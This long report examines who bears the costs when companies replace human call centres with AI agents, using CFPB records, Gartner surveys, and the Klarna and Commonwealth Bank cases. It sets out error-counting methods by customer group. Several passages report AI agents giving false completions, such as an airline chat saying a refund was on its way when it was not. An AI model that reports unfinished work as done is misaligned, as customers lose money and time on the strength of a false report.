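# Who bears the cost when AI agents replace human customer service

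## What changes when an AI agent becomes the main service channel

Customer service means handling questions, complaints and changes from people who have already bought something or who depend on a public body. Clerks once did nearly all of it, across a counter and later by phone. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer banking and credit, traced in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) how banks moved away from this. Branches came first, then call centres, then phone menus that sorted callers and cut costs, then live chat with staff, and finally software that answers in the staff's place. Phone companies, airlines, retailers and government offices have made much the same changes.

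Interactive voice response (IVR) is an automated phone system that callers steer by pressing keys or speaking short commands. It can take a payment or read out a balance, but only by following steps that a programmer set in advance. A chatbot is an automated system that answers customers in written conversation; many chatbots match keywords to prepared replies. An AI agent runs on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and can act on a customer's account, for instance by issuing a refund. An AI agent that customers talk to, usually by phone, is called a voice agent. Because an AI agent can accept a request in the customer's own words and carry it out, companies have begun to make it the main service channel and to keep people for the requests it doesn't resolve.

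Making an AI agent the main service channel shifts some work and risk from the company to its customers, some of whom can handle them better than others. This alone is not a reason to prefer call centres, which keep people on hold, close at night, and employ agents who may not understand a caller's accent. A fair comparison sets the AI agent against the call centre the company actually ran.

### One wrong charge, three channels

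Suppose a phone company charges a customer $45 for a router that she returned a month ago. Whatever the channel, she has to go through six steps to get the money back: reach the service, prove who she is, make her problem clear, get a correct answer, get the refund onto her account and, if any of that fails, reach someone who can fix it.

When a customer calls a human call centre about a return, the first step, ringing during opening hours and waiting for an agent, is often the worst. She then gives her account number and date of birth, explains the problem in whatever order it comes to her, and answers questions until she and the agent agree on what happened. The agent looks up the return and either enters a credit or sends a note to the billing department. The agent may have the policy wrong or forget the note, but the customer can ask for a supervisor, and if she rings again she will probably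 get someone else.

A phone menu answers at once and at any hour. A customer disputing a $45 charge has to key in her account number before a timer runs out, then fit her problem into one of the menu's options. "Billing" lets her pay the bill or hear her balance, and if she picks the balance, a recording reads out a total that includes the $45. No option issues a refund, so she has to press zero or say "agent" to reach a person, if the company still allows it. Some people don't get even that far. One person told the CFPB about a mistaken debt notice; the phone line and the online chat both required account details, and the person had no account.

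With an AI agent, she reaches the service at once and explains the problem in ordinary sentences, typed or spoken. The system checks her identity, retrieves the record of the return, matches it against the charge and sends an instruction to the billing software. When this works, it is a large improvement on the menu, and often on the queue. The refund needs the most care because it involves several steps. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, separates choosing an action, executing it, checking the state of the account afterwards, repairing any mismatch and telling the user the outcome. An AI agent can select the right refund but never issue it, or submit it and have the billing software reject it. If the customer still gets a message that the money is on its way, this is a false completion, meaning a report that a task is done when it is not.

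Speech adds a timing problem because customers may correct themselves after a pause. Xu and colleagues distinguish endpointing, the system's decision that a speaker has finished, from the moment when the system commits to one interpretation and lets an action depend on it. If a customer says "take off the router", pauses, and adds "the fee, I mean, not the rental", a voice agent that committed during the pause may already have started on the wrong change.

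False completions can come from people as well as software. A bank customer told the CFPB that a chat agent had promised to open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours. When no credit appeared, the next agent confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute and made the same promise. After another 48 hours, the customer was writing to a third agent. It is unclear whether these agents were people or programs, but the difference probably mattered little to the customer.

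Hassle cost is the time, effort and stress a customer spends getting a problem solved, and it arises at different points in the three channels. In the call centre, it comes mostly from waiting for help. With an AI agent, it may come after the conversation, when the $45 reappears on her next bill and she has to notice it, show what she was promised, and start again.

### Containment and resolution

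Companies use a few terms to describe how a contact ends. Escalation is the transfer of a customer from an automated system to a human agent. Containment is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved. Resolution is the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved.

Containment and resolution can move in opposite directions. Suppose an AI agent keeps 800 of 1,000 billing contacts and solves 560, while staff solve 160 of the other 200. Containment is 80% and resolution is 72%. The company then moves the option to speak to a person one menu deeper, and 100 of the 200 customers who would have reached staff no longer find it. The AI agent solves 20 of their problems, where staff would have solved 80. Containment rises to 90% and resolution falls to 66%.

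A manager whose dashboard shows only containment will see an improvement. Containment is also much easier to measure than resolution, because the phone log shows immediately whether a call reached a person. To measure resolution, someone has to check the account a month later or ask the customer. Savings rise with containment, at least on paper, because a customer who comes back twice about the same $45 can count as three contacts that used no staff time.

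Published figures often don't show which of the two a company has measured. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, counted about 84.6% of its self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 as resolved end to end within the messaging channel (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*). Tarre doesn't report any test of whether the customer's problem was solved, so someone who gave up on the chat and called the next morning may or may not be counted in the 84.6%.

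Failed contacts of this sort cost customers money. A credit card holder whose payment was due that day told the CFPB about a virtual assistant that "kept sending me in circles", with a late fee about to follow. If that customer never reached a person, the contact would count as contained, and the company would also have collected the fee. The CFPB raised the possibility that some firms prefer automated service because software may be less likely than a person to waive a charge.

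### Why companies switch, and how far they have gone

The CFPB repeated a 2017 estimate from Juniper Research, a market research firm, that a chatbot saves about 70 cents per interaction. But AI agents may not stay cheap. Gartner (2026), a business research firm that both advises and surveys service managers, forecast that one resolution by generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, above the cost of many offshore human agents. It expects data centres to become more expensive, vendors to stop subsidising their prices, and AI to take on harder tasks that use more computing. A company's saving per interaction does not show what it spends to resolve a customer's problem.

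AI agents can also extend the hours and languages in which service is available. Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) lists over 200 tasks that customers can complete at any time of day with the bank's chatbot, Ceba, such as activating a card or making a payment. A call centre needs a speaker of another language on every shift to offer it around the clock, while a single language model can converse in dozens of languages, though not equally well in all of them.

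AI has replaced fewer customer service staff than public discussion suggests. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20% had cut human agents because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a figure of 21% from a 2026 survey of 275 leaders, a difference too small to indicate a change with samples of this size. The organisations that made cuts in the 2026 survey had lost an average of 16.7% of their human agents over the previous 18 months. Across all organisations in that survey, the average cut was roughly 3.5%. Some companies have cut far more. Marc Benioff, the head of the business software company Salesforce, credited AI agents with reducing its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to Customer Experience Dive, though Salesforce sells AI agents and has a reason to advertise the result.

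However, layoffs are a poor measure of how hard it will be for customers to reach a person. A company that makes an AI agent its main channel can reduce its human staff without dismissing anyone. In the autumn 2025 survey, 55% of leaders had kept staffing stable while handling more customers, leaving less human time for each one. Gartner (2026) found that 63% were letting frontline numbers fall as people left, about twice the 31% who had made or were planning layoffs through early 2027. By the 2026 survey, 45% had a hiring freeze.

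The financial case has been weak so far. Only 4% of service organisations had got the return they expected from AI, according to a Gartner survey from July and August 2026 cited in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026). Gibson also reports that 7% had rehired people after earlier reductions and 11% planned to within 18 months. In February, Gartner (2026) had predicted that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI would rehire by 2027, under different job titles. It added that most of the recent cuts were partly due to the wider economy, so executives who blame AI for layoffs may be giving the more flattering explanation.

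### Two reversals

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that reconsidered replacing human agents with AI. In 2024 it announced that its chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 human agents, and in December it said it had hired nobody for a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in these decisions and that the result was "lower quality". He now thought customers should always be able to reach a person.

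Klarna's reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company had taken on two freelance agents at that point, and that a spokesperson described it as "very much still AI-first". Klarna had also used human agents through outside contractors all along. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped the new freelancers would eventually replace these "few thousand human agents". The technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested the chatbot, had found it limited but harmless because it recited the help pages accurately and quickly passed him to a person. Klarna's experience is therefore decent evidence that a company can misjudge the quality of automated service, but it reveals little about what happens when no human agents remain. Ivanova's report gives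 no figure for how many customers went without a solution.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The Finance Sector Union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls went up, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). The union told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", apologised, and let the 45 workers stay, move to another job in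 the bank or leave with a payout.

The rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot failed, because calls might have risen even further without it. Tarre puts the contact centre's volume at about 50,000 calls a day, so a reduction of 2,000 a week is under 1% of the total, and ordinary changes in demand could hide it. The bank's mistake was to declare the jobs unnecessary before it had seen calls fall. The bank kept using the technology, and by July 2026 its new platform was handling more than two million conversations a month by voice and message.

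### Which customers, and what they stand to gain

None of these figures distinguishes one customer from another, and four differences matter at nearly every step of a contact.

- Age: older customers are more likely to have lost some hearing and to pause in search of a word, and less likely to have the company's app, so a brisk voice agent or a login code on a smartphone can stop them early.
- Disability: a disability can close one channel and leave another open, so that a deaf customer may need a relay call, in which an operator or service converts between speech and text or sign language, while a blind customer may find the phone easy and the chat window unusable.
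- Language: people with limited English proficiency, the US legal term for those who do not speak, read or understand English well, fare especially badly with chatbots that respond only to particular phrases, as the CFPB warned.
- Literacy: someone who reads with difficulty can get lost in a chat that answers with paragraphs of policy, though the same person could explain the wrong charge aloud in a minute.

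These overlap. A retired immigrant with failing hearing and few years of schooling has all four, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Written chat, for example, avoids the hearing problem but is harder for someone who reads poorly.

AI service can also help these same people a great deal. A deaf customer can type to an AI agent that can issue refunds, without needing a relay operator. A Vietnamese speaker can ask about a bill in Vietnamese at midnight, and a customer who cannot read the bill can have a voice agent go through it line by line, as many times as needed, without trying anyone's patience. These benefits depend on the system working for that person, and speech recognisers make more mistakes with some speakers than with others.

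Customers as a whole seem to want both AI and human service. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 people in which half found contact easier when companies used generative AI, and 87% thought it essential to have the option of a human agent. Lawmakers in several countries have begun to require such an option. Commonwealth Bank passes a conversation to a specialist when, in the words of one of its managers, "a customer's language indicates vulnerability". This will identify a customer who writes that she is frightened or has lost her job, but it is less likely to identify one who hides her confusion, or who writes in a second language and describes her trouble in words the system does not flag.

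## How to count errors and costs by group

A company's overall resolution rate can stay the same while its service gets much worse for one group of customers. Measuring this requires deciding what counts as a failure, counting failures separately for each group, and working out who bears the cost.

### What counts as a failure

*Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), by Chad Maisel and Neale Mahoney for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, describes how one of them tried to get a refund for a cancelled flight. An airport agent promised that the money would come automatically, but it didn't. The phone line gave a wait time of more than two hours, so the traveller gave up. The next day an AI phone agent failed three times to handle the words "request refund" and hung up. The airline's chat then said, falsely, that the refund was on its way. Getting the money took another 22 minutes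 of chat days later.

That one refund took five contacts, and four of them failed in different ways. Most failures in customer service fall into seven types.

| Failure | What happens | What the company's records usually show |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The customer never gets as far as explaining the problem, because the line cuts off or the login needs a phone she doesn't own | Often nothing |
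| Misidentification | The system rejects the right customer or opens the wrong person's account | A failed login |
| Wrong answer | The customer gets false information and may act on it | A contact that ended normally |
| False completion | The customer hears that a task is done when it isn't | A solved problem |
| Abandonment | The customer gives up partway | A contained contact, if no human took part |
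| Long delay | The solution comes too late to prevent a fee or a missed payment | A solved problem |
| Unnecessary transfer | The customer has to go to someone else for something the first agent could have done | An escalation |

Transfers do more harm when the customer has to start again. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, call these cold transfers. In a warm transfer, the first agent stays to explain the problem to the next one. Customers in their survey preferred warm transfers even when they had to wait longer, but chatbots have typically made cold ones.

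The group failure rate is the share of a group's contacts that end unresolved. It doesn't include contacts where the customer faced a long delay or an unnecessary transfer but still got the problem solved. The time lost in those contacts belongs with the time customers spend on successful contacts. If several things go wrong in one contact, it should count once, under the failure that prevented a resolution.

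A company also needs to count errors both by contact and by problem. The flight refund took five contacts, four of which failed, but it is a success if the company counts only whether the problem was solved. Repeat contacts are common. In *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), the marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu summarize their own research and cite a 2010 study in which a third of complaining customers had to call at least twice.

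Failures of access are the easiest to miss. In December 2024 the CFPB sued Comerica Bank, which ran Direct Express, a prepaid card on which about 4.5 million Americans receive federal benefits. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Comerica Bank* (2024), a contractor's phone system cut callers off when the queue grew too long, dropping almost 25 million calls between April 2019 and June 2023, 3.5 million more than the contractor answered. Comerica's contracts set targets for average waiting time and for the share of callers who hang up while waiting, but neither measure counts calls that the system ends. According to the CFPB's *Comerica Bank* page, the agency dropped the case in April 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations. The callers were trying to reach human agents, so poor AI service didn't cause these failures.

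### What a failure costs and who pays

For any group of customers, the cost of a service over a month is:

**(contacts × group failure rate × cost per failure) + (successful contacts × cost of the time each one takes)**

The cost per failure includes everything that follows from it, such as further calls, a late fee, a refund that never arrives, or the stress of an unpaid bill. Maisel and Mahoney valued time at average hourly earnings when they estimated that hassles of all kinds, including spam calls and hidden fees, cost American families at least $165 billion a year. Using one rate for everybody avoids the problem with valuing time at each customer's own wage, which would make a pensioner's afternoon on hold cost almost nothing.

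Some of these costs are losses to everyone, and others only move money. Nobody gains from an hour on hold. If a customer never gets back a wrong $45 charge, however, the company has the $45. The two cancel out in a total for society as a whole, which is a good reason to keep a separate account for each party that can pay:

- the customer, in time, money and worry;
- a relative or friend who makes the calls;
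- the remaining staff, who get the calls that the AI agent couldn't handle, often from people who are already angry;
- the company, in repeat contacts, refunds and legal claims;
- public services, such as a benefits office or legal aid clinic that the customer turns to next.

The CFPB's complaint describes a Direct Express cardholder with a hearing and speech impediment whose replacement card never arrived. She and a personal representative each called at least three times a week for three months. She couldn't pay her rent or utilities, lost her electricity, paid a fee to have it turned back on, and borrowed $800 from the representative. The bank's own accounts would show few of these costs.

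The company can also end up bearing the cost, though usually only if the customer disputes it. Air Canada's website chatbot told a man that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. He paid full price, and the airline refused him a refund. A civil tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a review of how organisations respond to AI incidents.

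### A worked example with 100,000 contacts

Suppose a company receives 100,000 contacts a month, and 10% of them come from people its AI agent understands poorly, perhaps because of their accents or limited English. Human agents resolve 85% of contacts from each group. The AI agent resolves 55% of contacts from this group and 88% of the rest. A contact costs the company $6 with a human and $0.60 with the AI agent, and each unresolved contact costs the customer $15. These numbers are invented.

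| Per month | Humans for everyone | AI for everyone | AI for the majority, humans for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's unresolved contacts | 13,500 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Minority's unresolved contacts | 1,500 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Overall resolution | 85% | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| Minority's share of failures | 10% | 29% | 12% |
| Company's cost of handling contacts | $600,000 | $60,000 | $114,000 |
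| Majority's cost of failures | $202,500 | $162,000 | $162,000 |
| Minority's cost of failures | $22,500 | $67,500 | $22,500 |

When the company moves everyone to the AI agent, overall resolution falls by 0.3 percentage points, which a manager might reasonably attribute to chance. The company saves $540,000 a month. The majority's failures cost $40,500 less, and the minority's cost $45,000 more. Sending the whole minority to human agents would cost the company $54,000, a tenth of what it saved. That fraction is the minority's share of contacts, so it doesn't depend on the two prices per contact.

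The result is more sensitive to the cost of a failure. At $15 per failure, using human agents for the minority costs the company an extra $54,000 and saves those customers $45,000, so the AI agent has the lower combined cost even for the people it serves badly. The two options break even at $18 per failure, which is the difference in price per contact divided by the difference in resolution rates ($5.40 ÷ 0.30). A customer who has to call again about a router may lose less than that, but a benefit recipient who misses a rent payment loses far more. At $40 per failure, the minority would lose an extra $120,000 with the AI agent, more than twice the extra cost of human agents.

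Human agents may also serve some groups worse than others. If they resolved only 70% of the minority's contacts, perhaps because they struggled with the same accents, the switch would add 1,500 failures instead of 3,000, and the break-even point would rise to $36. A company therefore has to measure its call centre's performance by group before replacing it.

The table leaves out the time customers spend on successful contacts, and counting it favours the AI agent. Suppose a successful call takes 12 minutes with a human, including the wait, and 4 minutes with the AI agent. If customers' time is worth $15 an hour, the call costs them $3 with a human and $1 with the AI agent. Including this time raises the majority's gain from $40,500 to about $191,000 and cuts the minority's loss from $45,000 to $25,000.

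The option in the last column requires the company to know which customers belong to the minority. It could offer everyone a human agent instead, but every 1,000 majority customers who accept would add $5,400 a month. The $6 price also may not hold for a much smaller team, depending on how the company staffs the line.

### Why a company may gain from friction

When a customer calls back about an unsolved problem, the second contact costs this company $6 if a human answers and $0.60 if the AI agent does. With the AI agent, the company saves only a tenth as much by solving the problem the first time, while the customer's time is worth as much as before. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a bill on access to human agents, likewise describes companies saving on wages while customers lose time.

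Friction can also reduce what a company pays out. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, modelled a customer service department with two levels. Frontline agents can offer only limited compensation, and a customer who wants more has to insist on a manager. At one Indian call centre they studied, frontline agents for a seller of language courses couldn't give refunds and told callers who insisted to ring the US headquarters during business hours.

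In the model, every further step has a hassle cost, and a customer pursues a claim only if its expected value, the chance of success multiplied by the amount, is greater than that cost. Suppose two customers each have a $30 claim with an 80% chance of success, worth $24 on average. A man who hears well and has his account details ready has a hassle cost of $10, so he pursues the claim and gains $14 on average. A woman with failing hearing, who has to ask the agent to repeat everything, has a hassle cost of $26, so she gives up, and the company keeps the $24 it would have paid her on average.

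Compared with a service that paid valid claims without hassle, he loses $10 and she loses $24. Each customer loses the smaller of the hassle cost and the expected value of the claim.

An AI agent can change these numbers without anyone intending it. If the woman's hassle cost was $18 in the old call centre, she would have claimed. A voice agent that mishears her might raise it to $26, so she would not claim, and lower the man's from $10 to $5. Most customers would find the service easier and payouts would fall, so the company would see nothing wrong. If the company then improved the system until her hassle cost dropped back below $24, it would pay for both the improvement and her refund.

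Dukes and Zhu mainly find that a company can earn more with the two levels than without them. They add that some surveys suggest women, African Americans and Latinos face higher hassle costs, and that companies selling mainly to such customers would then pay them less compensation. But their work doesn't establish how many companies do this. According to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, they interviewed call centre managers at over a dozen firms and otherwise relied on anecdotes and published reports, without measuring customer service across industries.

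Dukes and Zhu also make a respectable argument for some friction. Having to take a laptop back to the shop stops a customer who is lying about a fault. This works if the hassle mostly puts off people with weak or false claims, but evidence from a public service points the other way. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of the US Social Security Administration closing local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, so those who gave up were more likely than other applicants to have qualified. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey, which is a concern for anyone who plans to keep a human line but shrink it.

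Refunds seem to follow a similar pattern. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) analysed nearly two million complaints that consumers had sent to the CFPB since 2014. Successful complaints brought an average payout of $1,470. People with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and companies responded to them more. Payouts rose when the regulator scrutinised companies' responses, but these same customers gained disproportionately. A complaints process that depends on the customer's persistence is therefore a weak remedy for customers already worn down by an AI agent.

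### Competition and reputation

The usual reply is that customers leave companies that treat them badly. *Customer Frustration by Design?*, a recap from the Marketing Science Institute, which helped fund Dukes and Zhu's research, warns that deliberately frustrating customers can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that companies which depend on keeping customers for years use fewer levels of customer service and offer more compensation, though they probably charge higher prices to cover it.

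*Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (Dou and Roh, 2024) offers better evidence because it studies what customers did. After the CFPB began publishing a database of complaints about banks' products in 2013, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more complaints. The effect was strongest where banks competed harder and consumers were more sophisticated. A reputation for bad service can therefore lose a bank business, but the effect is weaker where customers have less choice and less financial knowledge, and so need more protection.

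It also needs information. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints in the database, citing its legal powers and the risk of misleading information. It will still collect complaints and monitor how companies respond. It is unclear how much this weakens the effect Dou and Roh found, since borrowers may have been reacting more to the number of complaints than to the accounts.

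Many customers can't easily leave, either. In their 2019 summary, Dukes and Zhu noted that people were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and phone companies, which often have few competitors. Direct Express cardholders can't choose another bank to run the card, and their alternative is to open a bank account. Even where a competitor exists, inertia keeps some customers from leaving. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, found that people cancelled subscriptions far more often in months when their payment card was replaced and they had to renew actively. They estimated that the difficulty of cancelling, or forgetting to, roughly doubles sellers' revenue. The study didn't examine complaints, but customers who keep paying for something they no longer value are unlikely to leave over one bad phone call.

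A more hopeful argument is that AI can free staff to do better work. In numerical examples from the model by Dada and colleagues, a company that adds a chatbot doesn't always cut staff, and it may have its human agents spend longer on each customer before passing them on, which raises service quality. However, the model assumes that customers know how good each channel is and choose accordingly, so the company gains business by improving its service. The company doesn't have this incentive when customers can't see the quality in advance or have no other channel.

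### Average, gap or worst-off group

Even with perfect figures for every group, someone has to decide how to weigh them. The three options in the table compare differently depending on the measure used.

On average, AI for everyone looks fine. Resolution is almost the same as with human agents, and the company saves $540,000 while customers as a whole lose $4,500. At $15 per failure, the minority is even better off than with human agents, by $9,000. Defenders of this option can argue that the company gains enough to compensate everyone who loses, but that only justifies it if the company actually pays them. Customers who couldn't get through to dispute a charge will have the same trouble claiming compensation.

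The gap between groups is 33 percentage points with AI for everyone, 3 points in the mixed service and zero with human agents only. A gap is a useful warning of unfair treatment. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* defines fairness partly as equal treatment of consumers in similar situations, and two people with the same wrong charge are in a similar situation whatever their accents. But a company that aimed to minimise the gap would choose human agents only over the mixed service, although the mixed service serves the minority just as well and the majority better. It could even close the gap by making its service worse for the majority without helping anyone, a problem philosophers call the levelling-down objection.

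Judging by the worst-off group avoids that problem. AI for everyone ranks last by this standard because the worst-served group has only 55% of its contacts resolved. The other two options tie at 85%, so the average can break the tie in favour of the mixed service. However, this standard ignores how many people are in each group, so a tiny improvement for a worst-off group of 200 people would outweigh a large one for 90,000 others. The worst-off group also may not be the one with the most failures, since a group with fewer failures but a higher cost for each can lose more.

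Under the most defensible rule, a replacement is acceptable only if it raises no group's total cost, counting both failures and time, above its level under the old human service. Among the options that pass, the company chooses the one with the lowest average cost. However, this rule allows any inequality the call centre already had to continue. If human agents resolved only 70% of the minority's contacts, an AI agent that resolved 72% would pass. The company should therefore still report the gap between groups, as a reason to go on improving a service that has passed.

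All of these measures depend on how the company defines its groups. In the example, 45% of the minority's contacts go unresolved when AI serves everyone. If the company combines those 10,000 contacts with 30,000 others in a broader category, such as "customers over 50", the category's failure rate is about 20%, which again hides the worst-served customers. If a group is very narrow, a few failed calls can give it a high failure rate by chance. The company should choose the groups before it sees any results, because afterwards it could pick ones that make the service look good.

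## What live phone menus and chatbots have done to different customers

Judging whether an AI agent has made a group of customers worse off requires knowing how the old service treated that group. Figures for separate groups are hard to find because call centres usually report one average for all callers. The best come from people who called the lines themselves and timed the wait.

### How human call centres treated different callers

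In 2023 Florida began checking whether people still qualified for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, after a pandemic rule had kept everyone covered for three years. Families who didn't provide the requested information lost their insurance even if they were still eligible, and many could realistically provide it only by phone. UnidosUS, a Hispanic civil rights organisation, tested the state's phone line by having people pose as ordinary callers.

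*At Florida's Medicaid call center, long and discriminatory delays* (Dorn, Alvarez and Knight-Griffin, 2023) describes the first round of test calls in full. Two staff members made 20 calls in English and 20 in Spanish, one in each language at 9 am, 11 am, 1 pm and 3 pm on every weekday. They pressed the same keys except for the choice of language, and hung up when a person answered so as not to take time from real callers. English calls took an average of 34 minutes to reach a person, and Spanish calls took two hours. The longest English wait was 50 minutes. The system also cut off two of the English calls and six of the Spanish ones. With so few calls, the difference in cut-offs could be due to chance, but the difference in waiting time is much too large to be.

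UnidosUS repeated the test twice. It published the second round in *Long and Discriminatory Delays at Florida's Call Center* (2024) and the third, with 348 calls, in *Medicaid call center still fails Florida's Spanish-speaking families* (2025).

| Test period | Average wait, English | Average wait, Spanish | Cut off, English | Cut off, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | 34 min | 120 min | 10% | 30% |
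| January 2024 | 66 min | 47 min | 80% | 82% |
| September 2024–February 2025 | 13 min | 54 min | 5% | 45% |

The waits in the table cover only calls that someone answered. Dorn and colleagues also added the time lost on cut-off calls, which brought the Spanish average in 2023 to 2 hours 22 minutes. They assumed that a caller who was cut off would get through on the next attempt. If every new call carries the same 30% risk of being cut off, the average is about 2 hours 31 minutes. In January 2024, when the system dropped about four calls in five, a caller would have needed five attempts on average to reach anyone.

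By January 2024 the gap between English and Spanish callers had almost disappeared, mostly because the line had become nearly useless to everybody. A year later English callers had reasonable service, while Spanish callers waited four times as long and lost almost half their calls. Almost any voice agent would have looked good compared with the line in January 2024. One launched a year later would have had to meet a demanding standard in English and a very low one in Spanish. A baseline therefore needs to cover many months and measure each language separately. Federal statistics on state call centres give only an average of all callers' experiences, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Call Center Data Shows Trends Across States*.

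UnidosUS campaigns for Hispanic families and wanted Florida to change its phone line, but it published its method and offered the log of every call on request. The test's main limit is that it stopped when a person picked up, so it measured whether callers could reach the service but not whether they then got a correct answer.

Private insurers run many plans under Medicare, the federal insurance for older and some disabled Americans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, hires callers to test these insurers' phone lines under rules set out in its *2022 Part C and Part D Call Center Monitoring* (2021). Outside Puerto Rico, the foreign-language calls are in Spanish, Cantonese, Mandarin, Vietnamese, French and Tagalog. A call succeeds only if the caller confirms, within eight minutes of reaching a representative, that the representative can answer questions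 about the plan through an interpreter. To test service for deaf callers, CMS uses a teletypewriter (TTY), which sends typed text over a phone line. The caller must get the same confirmation, directly or through a relay operator, within seven minutes.

Insurers do fairly well on this test. According to a court decision published by FindLaw, a plan gets five stars for interpreters only if every valid foreign-language test call succeeds. CMS's *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2025) reports that Medicare health plans averaged 4.2 stars out of five for interpreters and TTY together. So human call centres can serve deaf callers and those with limited English proficiency when a regulator checks and the results affect insurers' earnings, as these ratings do.

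The test is easier to pass than it looks, though. It uses the line for prospective members, whom the insurer wants to win over, and timing starts only when a representative answers, so a wait in a queue like Florida's wouldn't count. The single score can also hide a complete failure in one language. CMS separately requires plans to have an interpreter ready within eight minutes for 80% of the calls that need one. If calls were spread evenly over the six languages, a plan that failed every Tagalog speaker would reach 83% and pass.

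CMS will drop the interpreter and TTY measure starting with the 2028 ratings, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Bass, Berry & Sims' *CMS Finalizes Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* gives high performance and little variation between plans as a reason for the removals. That makes sense if the purpose is to help people choose between plans, but anyone who later wants to compare a plan's voice agent with the human service it replaced will lose a useful measure.

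### What a phone menu demands of a caller

Callers in Florida heard a phone menu before they joined the queue. After choosing a language, they could key in an identification number or say "general information" to ask for a representative. They then heard nine more options, including star for renewing Medicaid, 1 for general information about programmes, 2 for health care providers, 3 for other Medicaid questions and 8 for legal services.

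A woman calls about a letter saying that her family's coverage is about to end. On the phone menu, star, 1, 3 and 8 could all be the right key. On a screen she could compare them, but the phone menu reads out one option at a time, so she has to remember "star" while she listens to eight more in case a better one comes. This takes working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Most adults can hold only about four unrelated items, and this capacity tends to shrink with age. Someone with early dementia may forget both the key and the reason for the call by the end of the list. Shorter menus help, but a company that cuts nine options to three usually adds a second and third layer, so the caller has to remember where she is in the menus instead.

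Phone menus are also easier to follow when they name the task before the key. A caller who hears "To renew your Medicaid, press star" can recognise her problem first and then remember one key. If the menu says "Press star to renew your Medicaid" instead, she has to remember the key before she knows whether she needs it.

Time-outs affect a different set of people. A man with arthritis or poor sight may need twenty seconds to find a number on a card and key it in. On a smartphone, he also has to take the phone from his ear to see the keypad, so he misses part of the recording. A blind caller's phone may read out the keys over the recording. In a relay call, the operator has to type out the options and the deaf caller has to read them and type a reply, and by then the menu may have timed out. Staff can also cut callers off too soon. TTY users type "GA", for "go ahead", to mark the end of a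 turn, and CMS warned insurers that a representative who forgets to type it may hang up on a caller who is silently waiting for it.

Older customers can also have trouble with the speed and sound of recorded menus. Age-related hearing loss usually affects high frequencies first, and phone lines remove some of them too. These frequencies carry many of the consonants that distinguish words. When a caller says "sorry?", a human agent slows down or chooses another word, while a recording starts again at the same speed.

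These mechanisms explain why menus should be harder for some people, but they don't give a failure rate. CMS's test calls give some idea of how the worst menus work in practice. CMS reported that every year it found plans whose menu had no clear option for reaching a representative and repeated "over and over" until the test call timed out. On foreign-language calls, its callers waited without choosing an option if the menu was only in English, since a real caller wouldn't understand the choices. CMS told insurers to connect anyone who pressed nothing to a person, a cheap fix that helps nearly everybody described above.

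Pressing a key on a phone menu works equally well for customers with a stammer, a strong accent or no voice, and a blind customer who pays a bill every month can memorize the sequence. These customers lose that advantage when speech replaces the keypad.

### Replacing the menu with speech

A large telecommunications company made this replacement and let researchers study it. In *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied the change as a natural field experiment, using a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change over time among customers affected by the new system with the change among customers who weren't, so that a general rise or fall in calls wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the system.

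At first, customers spent longer with the new system and asked for human agents more often, but both effects faded. Complaints fell and stayed lower. For simple requests, they fell among both experienced and inexperienced customers, while for complex requests, customers seemed to need some practice with the system before complaints fell. Complaints fell significantly more among older customers, women and heavy users of the old menu. When the system failed to recognise what customers said, they were more likely to ask for a person and to complain.

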